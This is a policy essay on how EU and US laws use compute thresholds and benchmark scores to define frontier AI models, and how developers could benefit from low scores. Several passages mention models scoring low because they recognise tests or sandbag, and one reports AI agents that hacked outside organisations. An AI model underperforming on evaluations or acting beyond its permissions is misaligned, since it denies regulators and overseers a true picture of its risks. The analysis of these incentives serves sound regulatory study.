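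Using safety tests would also remove the commercial penalty for a low score. A developer that hides its model's skill at mathematics makes the product look worse, but few customers choose a model for its knowledge of nerve agents. A low score on a test of that knowledge pleases both the public and the regulator. The model might score low because it lacks the knowledge, refuses to share it, or has learned to recognise the test, and the score alone doesn't show which.

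### The threshold in late 2026

By June 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed had taken over 10^25 operations to train. Some of these figures were estimates, because companies don't always publish them. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The total is probably now well above 30. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would include only those on the EU market.

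Bertuzzi also reported that experts and some EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it hadn't committed to doing so. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still had the 10^25 threshold and named no benchmarks. The Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says the threshold is under review.

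Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP would be the easiest change. It would free many ordinary models from the presumption, but it would also let more strong models trained with little compute escape it. Adding a high benchmark score as a second basis for the presumption would catch more of those models. If the Commission also accepted a low score as proof that a model over the compute threshold should be exempt, benchmark scores would effectively determine the outcome in both kinds of case, and developers would have much more to gain from a low score.

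Some of the companies affected might welcome a choice of tests. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, supported compute as an imperfect measure for now and called for an alternative based on capabilities. It opposed relying on benchmarks alone because they saturate, go out of use and lack standard methods. But if developers could choose the measure, each would pick one that exempted its model.

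## Lighter duties for lower scores in the EU Code of Practice

Low benchmark scores can also reduce a provider's duties after its model has entered the systemic-risk class. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a provider can skip some safety work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on benchmarks that the provider chooses and runs itself.

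### Who signed and what signing means

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but only the last is specific to systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reports that Meta declined to sign.

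The AI Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign the Code. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof. When it invited companies to sign, the European Commission (2025) said it would focus enforcement on whether signatories kept to the Code. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

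The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a full risk assessment before a provider releases a model. The provider identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add protections and assess the model again. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

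The provider must test the model itself and normally also bring in qualified independent evaluators. It sends the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 working days for most risks.

### The reference model

The "similarly safe or safer" provision applies to one risk at a time. A model might therefore qualify under it for cyberattack risk but still need the full assessment for biological weapons risk.

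The provider first needs a "safe reference model" for comparison. This must be a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or one that has passed the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. Older models can therefore qualify without having gone through the Code's assessment. But AI has advanced so much since then that few new flagship models would score as low as those older ones.

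The provider must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and protections. Under the Code, a provider is presumed to know this about its own models. To use a competitor's model as the reference, it would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.

Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A serious incident could therefore end its status as a reference. The provider would then have six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped.

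### Comparing the scores

The new model's scores must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must be relevant to the risk, lightweight and at least state of the art, but the Code doesn't name any. Providers may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.

Low scores alone don't qualify a new model for lighter duties. The provider must not foresee a materially different way for the model to cause harm. For example, if the reference model only writes text and the new one can operate a computer, the provider would have to consider what harm that ability makes possible. There must also be no reasonable grounds, such as a known difference between the models, to expect a material increase in risk.

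Suppose a provider wants to apply the provision to the risk of cyberattacks and compares two possible new models with its reference model. The scores are invented.

| Benchmark | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in code | 62.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Hacking exercises | 41.0% | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| Security knowledge | 80.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Average | 61.0% | 58.4% | 60.8% |

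Model A is 0.3 points above the reference on security knowledge. If that test has 1,000 questions, the difference is three answers, which the provider could reasonably call negligible. Model A meets the score condition.

Model B is six points above the reference on hacking exercises, so it fails unless the margin covers the difference. Its lower average doesn't help, because the rule applies to each score. This makes sense, because being worse at finding flaws in code doesn't make up for the risk of a model being better at hacking.

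Model B's provider might still argue that the six-point difference was due to chance. If the hacking test has 100 tasks and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about seven points. If this argument were accepted, a provider would benefit from choosing a short test, because a less precise result makes it easier to attribute a higher score to chance.

However, the Code also requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and other uncertainty. That should make the provider more cautious when a test is short, and even Model A's 40% may then be too close to the reference's 41%. The Code doesn't put a number on either margin. A test with 2,500 tasks would leave less room for dispute because it would reduce the standard error to about 1.4 points.

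Some allowance for chance is necessary, because a model exactly as capable as the reference model would score higher on any one test about half the time. With no allowance, it would pass all of three independent tests about one time in eight and all of ten about one time in a thousand, so providers that ran more tests would qualify for lighter duties less often.

Small increases could also accumulate. If each new model became the reference for the next, five releases that each gained one point would end up five points above the original. The Code doesn't address this directly, but it probably prevents it by requiring newer reference models to have completed the full assessment. A model that skipped parts of the assessment presumably wouldn't qualify.

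### What the provider can skip

A provider whose model qualifies no longer has to:

- bring in independent evaluators for that risk;
- give independent evaluators free access to the model for that risk after its release;
- update the Model Report every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified;
- publish a summary of the Model Report.

A provider whose model qualifies for the lighter duties must still identify risks, run its own evaluations, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report before release. The report must explain how the model meets each condition for the lighter duties.

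The Code also exempts providers from its security commitment, which covers protection against theft, for any model less capable than one that anyone can download. There is little point in guarding a model if thieves can get a better one for free. But the exemption doesn't specify how to compare capabilities, and it will cover more models as the downloadable ones improve.

### Why have the provision?

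In *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, used Anthropic's three sizes of model to explain the purpose of the lighter duties. Campos said a company that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together could show that Opus, the most capable, is safe and apply similar protections to the others. Most of the work would then go into Opus, with little extra for the two smaller models.

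Without the provision, a slightly smaller or cheaper version of a tested model would need the same outside evaluation as the original. Each small update would also need one if it counted as a new model. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so time they spend on a weaker model could delay work on a more dangerous one. The Code separately lets providers reuse the parts of a model's earlier assessment that still apply, which helps with minor updates. So the provision is probably most useful for new models that are weaker than one the provider has already tested.

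### The incentive to score low

The provider chooses and runs the benchmarks, and has less work to do if the new model scores low. It could get a low score by putting little effort into elicitation or by choosing tests that miss what the model does best. It could also interpret the margin generously. Nvidia sold weaker chips in China to stay under a limit, but an AI provider could stay under one without weakening its product, because models can score below their real ability on tests.

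The incentive is probably weak for a new flagship model, because the provider will want to advertise that it beats the previous one. It is stronger for a mid-range model close to the reference model, especially on tests of dangerous skills, since customers don't follow those results.

The Code has several rules against weak testing. The benchmarks used for the comparison must meet the same standards as the provider's other evaluations. Testers must minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging, and try at least as hard to draw out the model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it. They must also have the resources to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores.

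The Model Report must include all results relevant to the risk and explain how the provider elicited them. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. A provider that runs ten relevant tests therefore can't report only the three with low scores. A provider that runs only those three is harder to catch, although the AI Office could object that three tests were not enough.

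A provider that knows its scores are misleading can't rely on them, because it has reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher. Campos argues that the Code is harder to game because each detailed measure serves a broader commitment to keep risk acceptable. That makes deliberate gaming a clear breach, but the AI Office would still have to find evidence of it, and careless testing may look much the same from outside.

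The main weakness is that a provider's own test results can exempt its model from independent evaluation. Independent evaluators would be well placed to notice that a score was too low.

The AI Office can still check them, because it has enforcement powers to demand documents and evaluate models itself (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). In July the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations, including access to models through their programming interfaces, according to Sorainen (2026).

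The AI Office's small staff limits how much it can check. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the safety chapter's chairs supported expanding the AI Safety unit to 100 people. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office should still be able to repeat lightweight benchmarks for a sample of models.

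### Do common benchmarks cover the risks?

A provider that relied on well-known benchmarks could miss most of the risks in the Code. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the Code's lists of model capabilities and "propensities" (behavioural tendencies). The benchmarks included MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and the social-bias test BBQ.

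Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The researchers then tried three AI models as judges and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the full set because its labels best matched the experts'. A question could have several labels.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. No questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research. Only 31 tested offensive cyber skills and 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

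The researchers also grouped the labels under the Code's four main risks.

| Risk | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

The figure for manipulation is much too high. The judge counted most MMLU questions as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement, and the researchers then counted hallucination towards manipulation. But getting a history question wrong doesn't show that a model can manipulate anyone.

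The judge's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge found 76% of the capability labels the experts had assigned. These figures are weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on the rarest categories. If only 31 of the 194,955 questions concern cyber skills, the experts' sample probably contained none, so it couldn't be used to test whether the judge would recognise one.

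Some labels also look wrong. The judge labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, although the exam consists of difficult academic questions. Questions with that label make up more than half of those counted under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so the true coverage is probably lower than 1.7%.

The choice of benchmarks also limits the conclusion. Prandi and colleagues left out tests built for dangerous skills, such as SecureBio, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. The results therefore show a gap in six general benchmarks, which may not extend to the other tests available to providers. They are still good evidence that equal MMLU scores are almost useless for judging whether two models are equally dangerous in a cyberattack. A provider that relied on MMLU for that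 comparison would probably fail the Code's requirement to use relevant tests.

### Use and enforcement so far

According to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

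The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. The office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act applied to the incidents.

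None of these reports mentions the "similarly safe or safer" provision. No provider appears to have said publicly that it relied on it, and the AI Office has announced no decision about it. Companies may well be using the provision, since a sample safety framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a section on similarly safe or safer models. Outsiders might not find out, because providers don't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for models that qualify.

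## American bills that define a frontier model

California's legislature considered a benchmark test for frontier models more than a year before the EU published its Code of Practice. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. JD Supra described its aim as extra testing and due diligence before companies widely deployed the most advanced models. The benchmark test stayed in the bill for about five months. Three states have since passed frontier AI laws, and all three use the amount of computation to decide which models to cover.

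### SB 1047's benchmark clause

SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes, also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, "as assessed using benchmarks" in common use.

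The bill named no benchmarks and set no score. A developer would have had to decide which benchmarks were in common use, estimate how a 10^26-operation model of 2024 would do on them, and forecast its own model's results. The second step would have required extrapolating from the scores of smaller models, because no 10^26-operation model existed in 2024. The most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, names xAI's Grok 3 as the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025.

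The wording offered some protection against sandbagging. Coverage depended on the performance a developer could reasonably expect from its compute, so a low score after training would not by itself have exempted a model. The February version also covered models that scored too low on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability, so a developer could not have avoided coverage by training its model to fail only MMLU. This flexibility made coverage less certain, because in a dispute the state would have had to argue about what the developer should have expected, without a published number to cite.

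Benchmarks could also reduce a developer's duties under SB 1047. The bill's early versions let a developer declare that a covered model had no hazardous capability. A model could qualify if it scored lower on every relevant benchmark than another model that already had such a declaration, and had no greater general capability than that model. The EU's Code of Practice later adopted much the same idea for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

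### Why the clause disappeared

Wiener's clause was meant to keep the law useful as training became more efficient. It compared every future model with a 2024 model, so the compute needed to reach that standard would fall over time. If the compute needed for the same performance fell by two-thirds each year, close to the rate Epoch AI researchers estimated for language models up to 2023, the clause would have covered models trained with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, training a model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations would cost about $8 million, compared with $70 million for 10^26.

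Many start-ups can raise $8 million. The bill's opponents included Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Institute for Law & AI reports that legislators amended the bill repeatedly after critics argued that it would stifle innovation. By 19 July 2024, when the law firm Orrick (2024) described the bill, legislators had removed the benchmark clause. A covered model now had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and also cost more than $100 million.

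The amendment replaced the benchmark clause, which could bring in models below the compute threshold, with a cost test that models above the threshold also had to meet. The cost test could therefore only exclude models, and it would have excluded more as computing got cheaper. The final bill would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold.

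Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The deleted clause would have met part of this objection by covering cheap models with strong general performance, but it would not have covered a model that was good at biology and mediocre at everything else.

### What the states enacted

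A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. The total includes later fine-tuning by the developer. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

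New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further by covering some models made by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It also had a $100 million minimum for computing costs. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely tracks the other two states' definitions and thresholds but adds a mandatory yearly independent audit. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated.

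Under all three bills, a strong model can fall outside the definition of a frontier model if it was trained with relatively little compute. DeepSeek-V3, which scored higher than GPT-4o on the capability score proposed for the EU, would have needed about 30 times as much training compute to count as a frontier model in California.

SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The law also tells the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply before training. A benchmark score is hard to apply before training, so the department seems more likely to recommend a new compute figure than a test.

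Such a crude definition has a reasonable defence. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three laws, argues that lawmakers were right to begin by requiring openness, because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. If the main duty is to publish information, a developer whose harmless model is covered by mistake only has to do some extra paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, but the state loses only a report on it, because these laws don't require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

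### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The first version of the federal FRONTIER Act combined a compute threshold with tests of company size. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, and sorted the developers of such models into tiers.

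| Developer of a frontier model | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

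A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have reviewed these thresholds at least every two years but could only have raised them. The bill required the Under Secretary to consider gains in training efficiency, which make models below 10^26 operations more capable and are therefore a reason to lower the compute threshold. If models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, Congress would have had to pass another law to cover them. Even under the bill's emergency powers, the Secretary of Commerce could have suspended only models that met the definition.

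The bill used benchmarks at a later stage, when licensing organisations to assess the very large developers. An applicant had to describe the benchmarks it would use and how it would keep them up to date, and it could lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. A developer could still have gained from low scores on dangerous skills, but they wouldn't have exempted it from the law. Each developer would also have hired its own assessor, much as Russian universities hired QS. The bill tried to limit that conflict of interest with independence rules and an annual report to Congress on the assessors' ties to the industry.

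The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the July bill would also have prevented states from imposing new duties of this kind, and names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the bill's targets. The federal definition would then have mattered much more, because no state could have used a broader one to fill its gaps.

### Stronger federal bills

By December 2026 Congress was considering more demanding proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to check its models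 against both a state and a federal definition.

The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Mistakes in coverage would therefore be much more serious than under SB 53. A company whose model fell just inside the definition could lose months of sales, and a dangerous model just outside it could go on sale without approval.

A licensing law would also give developers a stronger reason to stay below its threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a developer could plan a training run of 9.9 × 10^25, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to come in 1.3% under an export limit. Giving up 1% of its compute would barely weaken the model. A developer that had planned to use 3 × 10^26 would have to give up about two-thirds of its compute, so a compute threshold is easy to avoid only when the planned run is close to it.

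Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. Enforcing a limit on capabilities would mean testing successive models, and a developer close to its limit would want its newest model to score low. Limiting inputs such as compute would avoid this problem, though a company could still make faster progress by finding better training methods.

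### Compute or capability?

Maldonado argues that the 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis and will soon cover too many models. She cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She also argues that the threshold will miss capable models. Developers can distil a large model into a small one, or let a model reason for longer when it answers, and neither method adds much to the small model's training compute.

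The first complaint is weaker than the figure of 200 models makes it seem, because one company may train many of them and the state laws put their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The second complaint is harder to answer, because a company that distils a rival's model can acquire much of that model's ability while staying far below 10^26 operations, and New York has removed the provision meant to cover such cases.

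Maldonado wants Congress to tell CAISI to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks, and to update it regularly. This would tie the law to the risks that worry legislators. But her proposal leaves CAISI to choose the tests and cut-offs, which SB 1047 also left open. She would have CAISI consult the private sector, so the companies with the most to gain from a definition that is easy to avoid would help to design it. CAISI could hardly avoid consulting them, since they know the models best, but it would need to check their advice against its own tests.

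Broad wording can avoid the need for a cut-off. Alongside its compute trigger, President Biden's 2023 executive order had a general definition covering models that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Models with safeguards against such uses were still covered. Under this wording, a single low score is much less useful for showing that a model falls outside the definition, but experts could disagree about what counts as "high levels of performance". The order used compute to decide who had to report.

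Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a usable definition matters more than an ideal one, and that developers can apply these thresholds before training begins. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a capability test could still control a model's release. Heim and Koessler propose using compute as the first filter and capability tests afterwards.

This combination works only if the dangerous models exceed the compute threshold. As long as the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest training runs, the threshold gives regulators an early look at them. It is much less useful for models that reach the same abilities a year or two later with less compute. To cover those, regulators need a way to add a model based on its performance, even if it falls below the threshold.

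### Who can change the measure

Export controls on supercomputers show why the power to update a threshold may not be enough. In the 1990s, American rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years afterwards.

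An agency that wanted to replace compute with a benchmark would need clear permission from Congress. Until 2024, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. In 2010, for example, the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower wasn't small, but a court upheld the department's definition as reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, so a court would now decide for itself which definition fits the law better.

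The July FRONTIER Act explicitly authorized the Under Secretary to raise the number of operations but gave no authority to use a different measure, so an attempt to add a test score would probably have failed in court. Broader authority would let an agency respond to new techniques, but it would also let unelected officials decide which companies the law covers. Even with that authority, an agency would usually need several months to several years to propose a rule and take comments, and the July bill added at least another 180 days before a new threshold could take effect.

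### Comparing models with the leader

The cut-off in a relative definition changes automatically when the highest score changes. Suppose a law covers every model within five points of the highest score on a test, and the models Ash, Birch and Cedar score 80, 76 and 73. The cut-off is 75, so the law covers Ash and Birch. If Cedar's developer then releases Cedar 2, which scores 83, the cut-off rises to 78.

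| Model | Score | Covered before the release of Cedar 2? | Covered afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | 76 | Yes | No |
| Cedar | 73 | No | No |
| Cedar 2 | 83 | Not yet released | Yes |

Birch's developer loses its duties because of a rival's work, even though Birch is as good at finding security flaws as it was the day before. If a retest then cuts Cedar 2's score to 79, Ash leads again, the cut-off returns to 75, and Birch's developer has to resume its safety work.

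A relative rule makes it harder for the leader to escape. With a fixed cut-off of 79.5, Ash's developer could avoid the law by lowering the model's original score by one point. Under the five-point rule, before Cedar 2 came out, it would have had to lower the score below 71, because Birch would have become the leader with 76. A drop of more than nine points is easier to notice. Birch's developer, however, needed a drop of only a little over one point. The rule is also no use on a saturated test, where dozens of models may be within five points of the leader.

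Whether the law should stop covering Birch depends on the kind of risk the law addresses. Birch may add little danger if anyone can already use Cedar 2 to find security flaws and Cedar 2 is at least as easy to misuse. But if Cedar 2's developer guards it well and Birch's developer stops guarding Birch once the law allows it, criminals will use Birch.

Lawmakers could soften these effects by keeping a model in the class for a fixed time, or until a regulator releases it. Under a similar arrangement in American chemicals law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances already made in the United States, and any substance not on it counts as new and faces extra control. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a frontier model could likewise leave the category once regulators understand its abilities and risks. The duties would then depend on what regulators know about the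 model rather than on a rival's release. Regulators would also have to study each model well enough to decide.

### Large companies and large risks

A company's size is easier to establish than its model's ability. Revenue appears in the company's accounts, and falsifying them risks prosecution for fraud. A size test also protects start-ups, and concern for them was the main reason SB 1047's benchmark clause failed. Supporters of the July FRONTIER Act argued in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to substantial AI investment would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

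Size tests also give companies an incentive to stay below the threshold, but a weaker one. Few companies would turn away customers to keep revenue below $500 million. Splitting into smaller companies would be cheaper, so the July bill counted affiliates together. Its broad definition of AI spending included training, security and evaluation, which made it harder for companies to move costs into another category.

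The larger problem is that revenue measures how much a company sells. A research company could spend $12 billion over three years on a powerful model, keep it for internal use and earn only $40 million. The July bill would have put it in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers required both spending and revenue. A company that gives its models away could also end up there, even though anyone could download and modify them.

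A bipartisan House bill to require shutdown controls for AI systems has a similar gap. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The bill would therefore not require a company to be able to shut down a system capable of serious harm until the company earned that much from such systems.

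Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

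## The US executive order with a classified benchmark

California, New York and Illinois use computation to decide which models their frontier AI laws cover, but a federal review process relies on a benchmark. President Trump ordered agencies to create the process in Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The benchmark and its threshold are both classified. Developers are not formally required to take part.

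### What the order contains

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about protecting computer systems from attacks that use AI. Section 3 deals with frontier models. It gave several agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. The lead agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's electronic intelligence service), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

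The first job was to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Under this wording, the director clearly sets the threshold, but it's less clear whether the director also decides whether each model meets it.

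The agencies' second job was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners get early access so they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems, such as those of banks and hospitals. The public launch comes later, but the order sets no minimum wait after the partners get access.

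Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens wouldn't qualify. However, the order sets no minimum for computation or company revenue, so a small company's model that used little computation could qualify if it was good enough at hacking.

The order doesn't require a developer to submit a model, wait for approval or answer the government's letters. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, a point the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) repeated in its summary. Strictly speaking, the classified threshold is not a legal threshold, because a score above it leads only to a request that the developer may refuse. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer couldn't rely on it in court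 to challenge a designation.

### Can a developer refuse?

Critics on the left and right argue that the order has created a licensing system in practice, citing mostly events from the five weeks after Trump signed it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the sequence. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners instead of launching it generally as planned, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced hours later that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. On 8 July the press reported that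 OpenAI had permission for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the arrangement a system of soft compliance. She said companies could not realistically refuse once the White House saw a national security risk (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai).

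The events of June are good evidence that the government can delay or stop a launch. They are much weaker evidence about the benchmark, since the agencies had until August to create it and nobody has shown that a test score decided either company's case. The export controls also relied on a different legal power, which the Commerce Department could have used without the order. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

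How much a developer gains from a low score depends on which account is right. If a company can refuse a request without consequences, it has no need to hold down its score. If refusal might lead to export controls, it has more reason to stay below the threshold, but the government could still restrict a low-scoring model if officials learned from other evidence that it was dangerous.

### An unpublished framework

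A White House official told Axios that the agencies' framework "was complete by the deadline" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*), and Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. Axios then reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the administration didn't plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

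Most of what the public knows about the framework therefore comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account, also from unnamed sources. The table separates this account from the text of the order.

| Subject | Text of the order | Press reports from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Models that reach a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
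| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Officials in charge | The NSA director makes the determination after consulting others | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
| Early access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review of models close to their final form |
| Security during the review | Protection against leaks, theft and misuse | Secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
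| Publication | The benchmarking process is classified; nothing on the framework | No plan to publish the framework |

The reported definition is broader than a test of hacking. "State-of-the-art" suggests a comparison with other models, as in the EU AI Act, and a national security risk could involve weapons as well as computers. According to Axios' sources, the framework defines neither term clearly. If that is right, an official has to use judgement, and the classified score may be one factor among several. The sources may also have described a general definition, while the benchmark is still used to decide individual cases.

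Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, suggests that a company's own staff might be unable to make full use of a new model while the government reviews it. AI developers use their unreleased models for research, so a month of restrictions could hurt them more than a month's delay in sales would. But unreleased models can also cause harm inside a company, a risk that few earlier proposals for regulating AI had addressed.

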